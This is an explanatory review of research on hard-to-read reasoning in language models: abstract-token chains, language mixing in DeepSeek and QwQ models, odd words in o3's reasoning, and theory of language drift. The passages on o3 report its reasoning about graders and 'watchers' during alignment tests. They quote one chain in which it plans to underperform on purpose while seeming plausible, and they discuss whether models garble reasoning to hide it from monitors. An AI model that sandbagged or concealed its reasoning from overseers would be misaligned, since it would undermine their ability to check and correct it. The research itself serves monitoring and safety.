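| Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 (accuracy, %) | Unchanged | Shuffled | First 32 tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
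| Written reasoning, fine-tuned | 89.8 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| Written reasoning, plus reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 81.6 | 80.8 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 87.4 | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| Abstract tokens, both stages | 90.6 | 82.8 | 84.6 |

Shuffling the tokens lowered the fully trained model's accuracy to 82.8%, close to the untrained model's 82.4%. Their order therefore matters, since shuffling would have made no difference if the tokens had served only as extra positions or as an unordered collection of symbols. Order seems to account for everything that reinforcement learning added, because the two abstract models scored about the same once their strings were shuffled. Accuracy was also higher with only the first 32 tokens in their original order than with the whole string shuffled.

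The match with the untrained model is partly a coincidence, since that model reached 82.4% by writing more than a thousand tokens. We can't infer from it how the trained model would do with no abstract string, which Ramji and colleagues do not report. After shuffling, the trained model kept more than nine-tenths of its accuracy, so most of its correct answers did not depend on the order. Some of the loss may come from unfamiliarity, because the model had not trained on random strings since the first round of its warm-up.

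A sequence can affect a model's answer without containing anything about the particular problem. The model might only need its strings to follow a certain pattern, and answer badly when they don't. Giving it a string from a different question would test whether problem-specific content matters. *CALR* (2026) applied this test to two other systems. One used discrete codes, and its accuracy stayed at about 53% when the codes came from another problem or were all the same, and barely changed when they were random or missing. The other reasoned in continuous vectors. Random vectors cut its accuracy from 43% to 1%, but vectors from another problem left it at 42%, so it needed vectors of the right kind but not ones specific to the question. Abstract Chain-of-Thought might behave the same way, and the shuffling test can't rule this out. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026)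 treats evidence that such tokens are necessary as a precondition for interpreting them.

The shortening test is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose with the number of abstract tokens the model could keep, from 84.6% with 32 to 86.4% with 48 and 87.1% with 64. Ramji and colleagues note that accuracy fell more when they cut written reasoning to the same length. But 32 tokens is at least a quarter of an abstract string and only a tiny part of a typical written solution. Although 32 tokens is barely enough to restate most of the problems, the written-reasoning model still solved 80.8% of them at that length, probably by doing the rest of its reasoning in the answer. The paper gives no answer lengths for these runs, so the abstract model may have done the same.

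### How much the symbols can hold

A choice among 64 equally likely tokens carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A full string of 128 tokens can therefore encode at most 128 × 6 = 768 bits, or 96 bytes. Allowing shorter strings adds only a few hundredths of a bit.

That is plenty of room for numbers. A single token could record the 36 in the egg problem, and the whole string could hold about 76 numbers of up to 1,000. In another of the paper's examples, the task is to count the five-digit integers that are divisible by 5 and have digits that add up to 20. The written solution adds the 597 that end in 0 to the 519 that end in 5, for a total of 1,116. Two abstract tokens can distinguish 4,096 values, so four would be enough for both subtotals. The wording of a solution takes more room. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply roughly 1.25 bits per token for QwQ-32B, and at that rate a written solution of 1,500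 tokens contains about 1,900 bits, more than twice the limit.

The strings must carry less than 768 bits of information, because the model doesn't use the tokens equally. During reinforcement learning, token F became far more common than the rest. The token frequencies roughly followed a power law, as word frequencies do in natural languages, and Ramji and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reuses tokens for recurring concepts. The evidence is weak, because random typing on a keyboard with a space bar produces "words" with a similar distribution.

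The 768-bit limit applies to the symbols, but the model can also use its internal states at those positions. In Qwen3-8B, each position has a vector of 4,096 numbers at every layer. At 16 bits per number, one vector takes 65,536 bits, about 85 times the capacity of the whole string. The model can't use all of those bits to carry information, but the comparison shows how little of its internal state the symbols could record.

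When the model works alone, its internal vectors depend only on the question and the tokens written so far. They add no new facts, but they can hold the results of calculations that the tokens don't spell out. Rows of dots can help for the same reason. Unlike a dot, an abstract token also passes up to 6 bits back to the first layer, so abstract tokens can lengthen a series of dependent steps. Someone who decoded the complete string perfectly would still miss whatever the model kept only in its vectors.

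### Tokens without a dictionary

Ramji and colleagues argue that the tokens give auditors something new to examine, because they form a separate, bounded segment that researchers can analyse. In a follow-up post, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo acknowledge that they cannot yet monitor the tokens in terms people can understand. They can examine each token's embedding, but not what the token does in a given context. They also argue that written reasoning is often unfaithful and so gives only "surface-level legibility". They would let users choose prose when they need to read the reasoning and abstract tokens when cost matters more.

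Written reasoning gives a reader something to check even when it is unreliable. Another example in the paper gives a triangle with sides a = 13, b = 14 and c = 15, and asks for the altitude from vertex A to side b. By the usual convention, A is an endpoint of side b, so no such altitude exists. The written reasoning describes the contradiction and the decision to treat b as the side opposite A. The abstract model makes the same substitution in its answer without comment, and a reader can't tell from its string whether the model detected the mistake or passed over it.

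Discrete tokens make some experiments easy, because researchers can log them, swap them between questions or delete them one at a time. Researchers could also try to train another model as a translator that recovers a prose solution from a string of tokens. The warm-up produces thousands of examples for this, since the model writes each string directly after reading a prose solution. The translator would need a control that sees only the question, because a capable model can guess much of a solution from that. It might also work for only one training run, since the most common token was F in the run with a warm-up and T in the run without one.

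In the earlier paper *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a vocabulary of 1,024 codes. An encoder compresses each block of 16 text tokens into one code, and a decoder turns the codes back into text. In the training data, they replaced the beginning of each worked solution with codes, varying the amount from one example to the next, and left the rest in prose. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 33.4% with full prose to 37.9%, and its output became about a tenth shorter. With a different training set, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

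When Su and colleagues replaced all the reasoning with codes, the same model's average fell to 15.0%. They suspect that the prose left in partly coded reasoning had helped the model connect the codes with language it already knew. Abstract Chain-of-Thought also used no prose reasoning before the answer, but it avoided a similar collapse. Its longer warm-up and reinforcement learning may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different models and data.

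Su and colleagues argue that their decoder reduces the safety concerns about opaque tokens. It gives readers a starting point for interpreting the tokens, which Abstract Chain-of-Thought does not. But 1,024 codes cannot distinguish all the passages that 16 tokens can form, so the decoder has to infer some of the wording from the question and may get it wrong. The paper doesn't report how accurately the decoder restores the text. A decoder also learns which text each code replaced in the training data, but the model may have come to use the code for something else.

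## Mixing languages in the middle of reasoning

A reader who finds a Chinese word in an English derivation can look it up, unlike an abstract token, which has no meaning outside the model that uses it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in this way. It learned to reason without first being fine-tuned on human-readable solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that they skipped this usual step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

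Training scored each of R1-Zero's 16 attempts at a question only on its answer and format, so the reward did not penalize mixing languages. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the mixing came from the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned mostly from Chinese and English text and could continue a sentence in either language. Reinforcement learning could then make mixing more common whenever a successful attempt happened to contain a Chinese phrase, even if the phrase had not helped.

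### A reward for staying in one language

To make R1 more readable, the developers first fine-tuned it on thousands of conversational examples. Some of these were R1-Zero's own chains, which people had filtered and corrected, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). They then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

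A chain of 200 words with 10 in the wrong language scores 0.95. This small penalty can determine what the model learns from questions it always gets right, because an attempt's advantage depends on the spread of scores within its group. Suppose all 16 attempts are correct, and eight score 0.95 for language and eight score 1.00. Their advantages are then −1 and +1, because they differ only in language score.

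Guo and colleagues report that the reward slightly reduced performance. They tested this on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which they trained with and without the reward for about 5,000 steps. The model's language consistency stayed stable with the reward and gradually declined without it. AIME accuracy was comparable in the two runs, but the model trained with the reward scored slightly lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

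They published these results as curves without exact values. The language consistency graph runs from about 0.86 to 1.00, so the model kept to the target language for most of its words even without the reward. The LiveCodeBench graph spans about 12 percentage points, which includes the improvement during training, so the loss must have been smaller than that.

The experiment shows that the reward works and that it lowered performance only slightly in one 7-billion-parameter model. The drop is not evidence that the foreign words had been helping, because any second reward competes with the reward for correct answers. A reward for tidy punctuation might have lowered performance just as much, and Guo and colleagues did not run a control of this kind.

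The scores of the full-sized models don't settle the matter either, because R1 and R1-Zero differ in too many ways. R1 scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 (79.8% against 77.9%) but much lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). R1's largest loss came before the language reward was introduced, when an early version fine-tuned on the readable examples scored only 59.0% on AIME. The developers attribute this to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning with the language reward then raised the score to 74.0%.

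### Counting the switches

The most direct study of whether mixing helps is *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, by Li, Xin and colleagues (2025). They first needed a way to detect switches, because Chinese mathematics normally contains Latin letters. Their program removes formulas, digits, operators and Greek letters, and ignores single letters, function names such as "sin" and short runs of capitals such as "ABC". It then sorts the remaining text into Chinese characters and English words, and counts a switch wherever one follows the other.

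Several models answered the MATH-500 problems in both English and Chinese. On the English versions, the reasoning models mixed languages in fewer than 1% of answers. The table gives the results for the Chinese versions.

| Model | Answers with a switch | Switches per answer | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
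| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

R1 switched languages in more of its answers than R1-Zero, which seems to contradict the developers' account. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they made the models always choose the most probable next token. Another explanation is that the developers' language reward measures the share of words in the target language, not the number of switches. R1 switched often, but only for a word or two, while R1-Zero switched rarely but wrote more foreign text in total (last column). R1 was therefore more consistent by the developers' measure.

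Li and colleagues identify outcome-based reinforcement learning as the training stage that triggers mixing, but they concede that the models in the table also differ in other parts of their training. They therefore examined successive versions of one small model during reinforcement learning. The share of mixed answers rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. In most versions that produced both kinds of answer, the mixed answers scored higher, but at step 1,200 they scored lower (0.555 against 0.611). The percentages are consistent with only 64 answers per version, which would leave nine unmixed answers at step 1,200. The problems were in English, and the larger models hardly mixed languages on English problems, so the result may not apply to them.

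QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in four patterns. In the first, switching saved tokens or avoided ambiguity. For example, "undefined" is one token, while either Chinese equivalent takes two and has a second possible meaning. In the second, the model switched for technical terms, such as "polynomial long division", and in the third, for stock phrases, such as "Final Answer". In the fourth, it changed language completely when it got stuck, and it often still failed to solve the problem.

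### Holding the model to one language

To test whether switching languages affected accuracy, Li and colleagues restricted QwQ-32B-Preview to one language by blocking every token in the other. On the Chinese version of MATH-500, restricting the model to Chinese lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.0017).

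The result was the opposite on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, where the model did better when confined to Chinese. Li and colleagues propose that the model is stronger in Chinese on these problems but switches to English out of habit.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself disturb a model that has learned to switch languages. The block removes words the model would have chosen, including stock phrases such as "wait, let me double-check this", which may prompt the model to check its work. Accuracy could therefore fall because the model checks less, even if mixing languages has no advantage in itself. The examination result shows that blocking does not always lower accuracy, but it does not establish how much blocking disturbs the model, because the benefit of staying in Chinese may have outweighed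 the harm.

The model may simply reason best in whichever language it learned a given kind of mathematics in, which would be a simpler explanation than a benefit from mixing. Its unrestricted scores are consistent with this. On MATH-500, it scored 92.6% on the English problems, where it almost never switched, and 90.6% on the Chinese ones, where it switched often. On AIME 2024, it scored 53.3% on the English problems and 36.7% on the Chinese ones. On the examination problems, it scored higher in Chinese, with 87.7% against 84.3%. If the explanation is right, switching out of Chinese helps by giving the model access to English, and reasoning entirely in English would do at least as well.

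In DeepSeek's experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to stay in one language gradually, without an abrupt block, and its mathematics scores hardly changed. This suggests that much of the 5.6-point loss may have come from the block, though the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models. Li and colleagues also cite work by Xie and colleagues in which a smaller model did worse on logic puzzles when it mixed languages.

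A fairer test would fine-tune two copies of one model equally on the same solutions, written in a single language for the first copy and in a mix of languages for the second, and then let both write without blocking any words. If the second copy did better, that would be evidence that mixing languages is better for reasoning.

### Letting a probe choose the switches

Li and colleagues also tried to improve on the model's own choices about when to switch languages. At points where QwQ-32B-Preview had switched, or had been close to switching, they generated the rest of the solution both with and without the switch. They labelled a switch beneficial if only the version with it reached the right answer, harmful if only the version without it did, and neutral otherwise. Of 2,670 labelled points in the examination problems, 76% were neutral, 14% beneficial and 10% harmful.

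They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the model's internal state. While the model wrote, the probe could block a switch that it classed as harmful or force one that it classed as beneficial. To find places for new switches, the researchers looked for positions where both languages were likely, using the score

(p_en + p_ch) × H

where p_en and p_ch are the total probabilities of an English and a Chinese token, and H is the entropy of the choice between the two. If each language has a probability of 45%, H is 1 bit and the score is 0.9. If one has 89% and the other 1%, the score falls to about 0.08.

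Across five random splits of the problems, the probe raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH-500 (standard deviation 1.01) and 2.92 points on the examination problems (standard deviation 2.12). Each split held back a fifth of the problems for testing, so these gains amount to about 1.6 problems out of 100 and 0.7 out of 24. On AIME 2024, a probe trained on the examination problems added one correct answer out of 30, and a probe trained on MATH-500 added none.

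The gains also don't match how well the probe predicted. Li and colleagues gave it a point for each correct intervention and deducted one for each harmful mistake. Its average score on the examination problems was almost zero (0.00014), yet accuracy rose more on these problems. The labels are also weak, because changing any word can change the rest of a long solution and will sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one. Replacing the word with a synonym in the same language would show how often this happens without a switch.

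### Reasoning entirely in another language

A related question is whether a model should reason in English at all. In *EfficientXLang*, Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025) asked three open models to reason through mathematics problems in English and seven other languages, but always to give the final answer in English. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1, which followed the language instruction most reliably. Token counts are averages over four sets of problems, and accuracy counts only attempts that used the requested language.

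| Language | Tokens (change from English) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,816 | 75% | 78% | 66% |
| Chinese | 3,009 (−21%) | 75% | 70% | 55% |
| Russian | 3,276 (−14%) | 74% | 71% | 60% |
| Spanish | 2,677 (−30%) | 74% | 72% | 55% |
| Arabic | 2,738 (−28%) | 74% | 69% | 53% |
| Turkish | 3,498 (−8%) | 74% | 65% | 50% |
| Hindi | 3,521 (−8%) | 74% | 66% | 50% |
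| Korean | 2,140 (−44%) | 74% | 61% | 46% |

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that reasoning in other languages can save 20 to 40% of the tokens without losing accuracy. This holds on MATH-500, but on AIME every other language did worse than English. Korean saved the most tokens but lost the most accuracy, 20 points on AIME 2025. The MATH-500 scores also need some caution, because R1 scored about 75% here but 97.3% in its developers' tests, which suggests that the grading rejected many correct answers.

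Some of the other models' savings are meaningless. For example, QwQ-32B appears to use 90% fewer tokens in Korean, but only 6% of its reasoning chains were in Korean.

A chain may be shorter in one language than in another because the tokeniser divides the same content into fewer tokens, or because the reasoning has less content. Translating the chain into English separates the two effects. Suppose R1's Chinese chains, at 3,009 tokens, took 3,400 tokens when translated into English, compared with 3,816 for its original English reasoning. The Chinese chains would then contain about 11% less text, and writing that text in Chinese would save a further 12% of tokens.

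Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the chains into English and report that they were still shorter than the original English chains, so the tokeniser cannot account for the whole reduction in tokens. But GPT-4o may have condensed some of the text as it translated. It also judged most of the translations better than the English chains, but it had instructions to favour concise reasoning, so its judgements partly reflect length.

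One example suggests that the shorter chains leave out checks. Asked to simplify √242, Qwen3 factorised the number and reached 11√2 in both languages. It then checked the answer only in English, by squaring it and repeating the factorisation in a different order, and found no mistakes. The checks were unnecessary here, but on AIME they may catch real errors, which would help explain why the shorter chains were less accurate.

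Chinese does not reliably use fewer tokens than English, even though a Chinese sentence usually has fewer characters than its English equivalent. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) compared token use on programming tasks and found that the effect of language depended on the model. GLM-5, a Chinese model, used only 2% fewer tokens in Chinese than in English.

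### Non-Latin script in GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reported an increase in foreign words in otherwise English reasoning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha.

The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, but they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. This resembles QwQ-32B-Preview's habit of changing language when stuck. Difficulty could cause both the loops and the foreign words, so the association doesn't show that either causes the other. It also doesn't suggest that the foreign words improve the reasoning, and the card doesn't compare accuracy with and without them. The card doesn't establish what caused the increase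 either, and researchers disagree about why OpenAI's models write strange reasoning.

A count of scripts is only a rough measure of language mixing. It misses Spanish or German words in English text, and it may include Greek letters used as mathematical symbols, which Li and colleagues removed.

### What a translation can recover

Mixed reasoning is harder to read, but most of it is easy to translate because the words keep their ordinary meanings. "When x = 0, the division becomes undefined" means the same thing whether the last word is in English or Chinese. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes an even simpler case. The model s1, which learned to reason from English examples, wrote at least 92.5% of its sentences entirely in English when it answered questions in other languages. When it did mix languages, it mostly quoted a phrase from the question and then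 discussed it in English.

Translation fails when the model no longer uses a word in its usual sense. The translator will supply the dictionary meaning, which may produce a fluent sentence that misrepresents the reasoning. In a repetitive loop, a word may have no function at all, and translating it can make it seem meaningful.

A translator may also correct mistakes in the original. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model labels a side of a triangle incorrectly in Chinese, then switches to English with "Wait, no, in standard notation" and corrects the label. If a translator fixed the first label, readers would not see the error or understand why the model corrected it. Translating everything into English would also hide the switch, which can be a sign that the model is having difficulty. A reader can avoid both problems by keeping the original next to the translation.

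Even an accurate translation may not explain why the model continued as it did. At about a quarter of the labelled points in the exam problems, adding or removing a single language switch changed whether the final answer was correct. So words that a translator would treat as equivalent can lead the model to different answers.

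## Unusual words in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and later models

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, filled stretches of its chains of thought with English words such as "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow" and "marinade" in places where no dictionary meaning fits. It also used some readable words, such as "watchers", in its own sense. OpenAI does not show users o3's raw reasoning, so most of what outsiders know comes from two joint publications by OpenAI and Apollo Research. One, by Schoen and colleagues in 2025, is about training models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). The other is a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026).

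### How often the words appear

Schoen and colleagues looked for unusual words by comparing each word's frequency in the reasoning with its frequency in general web text and picking out extreme ratios. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) reports in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* that "marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often as in web text when the model answered science questions. The ratio was 6,943 in alignment tests, which give a model the chance to deceive someone or break a rule. For "overshadow", the ratio reached about 60,000.

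These ratios do not show how much of the reasoning is strange, because the words are rare in web text to begin with. If "marinade" appeared once in a million words of web text, a ratio of 8,344 would make it one in 120 words of the reasoning, or one in 1,200 if it appeared only once in ten million.

One garbled passage in the model's reasoning reads "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". The text just before it is in clear English and is about whether anyone would look beyond the model's own tests.

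Some of o3's unusual words, such as "marinade" and "illusions", also appear in excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max published by the independent evaluator METR. GPT-5's reasoning also has stray quotation marks where a word should be, and blocks of dots that are nearly all 16 dots long. Two published chains of thought from GPT-5.2 contain none of the unusual words, but two are far too few to show a trend.

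### Words that changed their meaning

Metagaming is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model when its scenario doesn't include grading or monitoring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked metagaming during part of o3's outcome-based reinforcement learning, on tasks meant to make the model more capable, before OpenAI gave it any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment-test chains of thought containing a remark that the scenario might be such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

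They also looked at how the model used "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five of the test scenarios. An "aggregator", for example, could be a program in the task or an imagined system that adds up the model's marks. The model rarely used these words early in training but used them more often later, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario. In one o3 chain that 1a3orn quotes, the model plans to do badly on purpose and adds, "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests."

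This semantic drift is harder to detect than an odd word like "marinade". Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the shifted words only by reading many chains of thought, because a word like "scoreboard" looks normal until a reader asks which scoreboard it refers to.

The model also wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in these scenarios, at up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model used its name loosely to refer to deception, evaluation and alignment. METR interpreted GPT-5's mention of Redwood as a wrong guess about who was testing the model, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the model may not have meant the organisation.

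Each of these shifts is small. "Watchers" is a natural enough word for people who might be reading. 1a3orn has objected that new jargon does not make a new language. Schoen does not claim that it does, and compares the chains of thought from before safety training to hasty phone notes that only their author can read.

### Six possible causes

1a3orn proposes six causes for strange language in reasoning, and expects several to operate together.

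The explanation safety researchers discuss most is that models develop a more efficient language. Under this explanation, a model extends the meaning of one word because the new sense is useful, then does the same with others, until it has a notation that works better than English for solving its training problems. The words could also be accidental by-products of training. An odd word that happens to follow good reasoning can become a habit, even if it doesn't help the model.

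Filler might help a model abandon an unproductive line of reasoning by pushing it further back in the text. In one chain of thought, a long run of "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" ends with "Ok I'm going insane", and the model then returns to the question in clear English.

Concealment would mean that the model garbles its reasoning because people read it. 1a3orn finds this implausible as long as developers don't adjust the model based on what its chains of thought contain. Drift would mean that words change their meanings for no purpose, because nothing in training keeps them fixed, just as the language of an isolated island changes over centuries without becoming better suited to life there. Two competing habits might also become active at once, so that the model mixes them. In that case, 1a3orn would expect strange language mainly on unusual questions, such as ones that combine two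 hard topics, and would not expect it to increase much during training.

| Cause | Effect of removing the words | Effect of rewarding brevity |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient language | Accuracy falls a great deal | The notation spreads, because it expresses more per token |
| Accidental by-products | Accuracy falls slightly or not at all | The words disappear, because they cost tokens and earn nothing |
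| Breaking out of a rut | Accuracy falls when the model is stuck, unless other filler replaces the words | The runs get shorter but survive where they are worth their cost |
| Concealment | Plain wording leaves accuracy unchanged but exposes the plan | Little effect |
| Drift | Ordinary equivalents work as well, while deletion hurts as much as deleting any other words | Long expressions become rarer, but meanings still wander |
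| Competing habits | Accuracy stays the same or improves | The tangles become rarer |

1a3orn predicts what removing the words would do in two cases, when they are an efficient language and when they are by-products. The other predictions follow from how each mechanism is supposed to work. The cause may also change during training. Words that start as by-products might later help the model escape a rut, and then acquire a real function in the reasoning, so the same test could give different results at different times.

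### Concealment and compression

The frequency of these words is evidence against the idea that models use them for concealment. "Marinade" was about 20% more common when models answered science questions, where they have little to hide, than in alignment tests. A model could still sometimes use an odd word to hide something, but that would not explain why the words are so common.

Compression doesn't explain the repetition well, because writing "illusions" four times in eight words doesn't shorten the text. It could still explain the clipped sentences and the words used beyond their usual meanings, so the informal evidence from other models is relevant.

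One small experiment compared the reasoning of two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other with ordinary instruction tuning. The reinforcement learning version's reasoning had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token. If reinforcement learning packed more information into each token, entropy should have been higher, because the reasoning would draw on a wider and more even range of tokens.

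This is weak evidence. Text written for users varies its wording for style, which raises entropy without adding useful information. The measure also ignores context, so a model reciting a book from memory would appear to convey a lot of information. Training might first remove padding, which lowers entropy, and only then compress what is left. The experimenter raised this possibility but found no public series of checkpoints from one training run to test it on. The experiment didn't include o3.

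DeepSeek's V3.2 is a more telling case because its developers did penalise length. Many of the abbreviations in its reasoning save no tokens, even though the reasoning loses verbs and spaces as it goes on, in what looks like an emerging shorthand. In a puzzle about animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. One passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand and would have taken 89 with the words written out.

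The model seems to imitate the way people write hurried notes. Some open models' chains of thought even contain Chinese typing errors, where the wrong character sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically on a Latin keyboard. Language models don't use keyboards, so they most likely learned these errors from human text.

### Gibberish that accompanies success

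The best evidence that unusual words are by-products of training comes from *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025), which describes Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters trained to write and repair software. The paper mentions in passing that gibberish usually lowers rewards and becomes rarer at first, but can increase later "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially in software engineering tasks.

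Training reinforces gibberish when it appears in a larger share of the successful attempts than of the failed ones. The team had the model make eight attempts at each problem. Suppose two succeed and score +1, while six fail and score −1. The average is −0.5, so each success is 1.5 above average and each failure is 0.5 below. If gibberish appears in one success and three failures, the effects cancel (1.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0). If it appears in one success and only one failure, the net effect is +1.0, and training makes it more common.

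Gibberish therefore spreads only if it appears more often in successes than in failures. That can happen by chance in a group of eight, because the model tends to lapse into gibberish after reasoning well, or because the gibberish helps. Meta's remark does not rule out the last possibility, but the lower rewards early in training suggest that gibberish is not useful in general.

Pressure to be brief is unlikely to have caused the gibberish. The team relaxed its length penalty over the first 10,000 training steps and describes it as applying to mathematics and competitive programming, but gibberish grew most in software engineering.

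Meta's procedure also shows how a strange habit could pass from one model to the next. For software engineering, the CodeGen team trained a model with reinforcement learning, selected its good attempts, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process. Their example selection rules favour long attempts that pass every hidden test without tool errors. An attempt with gibberish in the middle could meet all these conditions.

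### Repetition and drift at different stages

The extreme repetition in o3 and the drift in its vocabulary seem to have different origins. After the first paper, OpenAI released a few more of o3's chains of thought, from after its capabilities training but before its safety training. In them, o3 already uses "Myself" and "Redwood" in peculiar ways, but runs such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" are far rarer than in the finished model. Schoen concludes that safety training caused most of the repetition.

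Schoen thinks the most likely cause is an early stage of the safety training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on example chains of thought about its safety rules. If so, the idea that the repetition is a by-product of reinforcement learning, or a more efficient language learned through it, fits less well than it first seemed to. Competing habits are a better explanation, because fine-tuning would have added a second style of reasoning to the one o3 had already developed. Nobody has tested this by repeating the safety training with different examples.

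The wording had already drifted earlier, when the reward depended only on results. This suggests that reinforcement learning is the cause, but the evidence comes from one company's model and a few published chains of thought.

### Can training prevent drift?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied drift mathematically and in small models. For a question with possible chains z and answers y, they define a model's drift as

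Σ P(z, y) ln [P(z, y) / π(z, y)]

averaged over questions. P is the probability that a person would write that chain and answer, and π is the probability that the model would. The drift is zero if the two always agree, and it grows when the model rarely writes things that people often write.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning provably puts no upper limit on how far a model's chain of thought can drift, because the chain can change in any way that leaves the answers correct. Supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, because it pulls the model towards a fixed set of examples. That limit may be high, however, so the proof does not conflict with the idea that fine-tuning made o3's reasoning worse.

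Another of their theorems states that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. They conclude from this that improving monitorability may be impossible without harming performance on the hardest problems. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because their measure of drift counts changes in answers as well as in chains of thought.

Suppose people give the right answer to a question 80% of the time and a particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and each answer always comes with the same chain of reasoning. A model that uses the same chains but gives the wrong answer 1% of the time has a drift of 0.43. If it improves until it gives the wrong answer once in a million attempts, its drift rises to 2.26. A cap of 1.0 would rule out the improved model, even though its reasoning for each answer is exactly as readable as before.

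Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that if a model writes a chain that leads people to a wrong answer and then gives the right one, the chain's meaning must have changed. That may be true of problems people can't solve by reasoning, but on many others the model only has to make fewer mistakes than people do. They have not yet tested this theorem experimentally.

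Their experiments test whether drift occurs at all. They trained three base models on GSM8K, with either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on written solutions, and repeated each training run five times. Three other small models then read part of a chain, without the question, and tried to predict the original model's answer. The table compares the two kinds of training at similar accuracy. A negative score means chains were harder to follow after reinforcement learning.

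| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift arises when a model has to discover new ways of solving a task. The results fit this explanation, but they come from three models from different developers, which differ in many other respects. The scores may also partly reflect format, because fine-tuned models learn to write tidy solutions in which the answer is easy to predict.

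Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement learning runs had more trouble following one another's chains of thought than fine-tuned models did. This also suggests that the unusual wording reflects aimless drift rather than the development of a better language, since the runs should have converged on one notation if it were clearly best for the task.

### No evidence of higher accuracy

No published test shows that o3's unusual words raise its accuracy. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the model's answers with and without the words, and outsiders cannot run one without access to the raw reasoning.

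For a time, the closest thing to evidence came from open models. In 2025, Arun Jose reported that DeepSeek's R1 and other models sometimes wrote illegible chains of thought, and that removing the illegible parts lowered performance. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) repeated the R1 experiment with Jose's code but used a different hosting company. R1 answered each of 100 graduate-level science questions three times, and GPT-4o scored the illegibility of its chains of thought.

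The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no chain scored above 5, whereas about a fifth had scored 7 or more in Jose's data. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8%. On the questions where the original chains had been worst, it fell from 78% to 48%. Much of the gibberish probably came from the first host setting the model up incorrectly, rather than from how R1 had learned to reason.

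Jose found this convincing and accepted that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. He still thinks the models made some use of the illegible text, and notes that such text could help a model even if readable reasoning would help more. nostalgebraist agrees that the new run does not test this.

Users have also put o3's unusual words in their prompts. When one user scattered "disclaim", "marinade" and similar words through a request for a puzzle, o3 ignored them, although it commented on other random words. When asked to work out what a string of the words meant, it tried ciphers and synonyms, gave up, and then repeated the string 14 times. This suggests that o3 can't explain the words, but they may still have a function when it writes them in its own reasoning.

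### Is drift the default?

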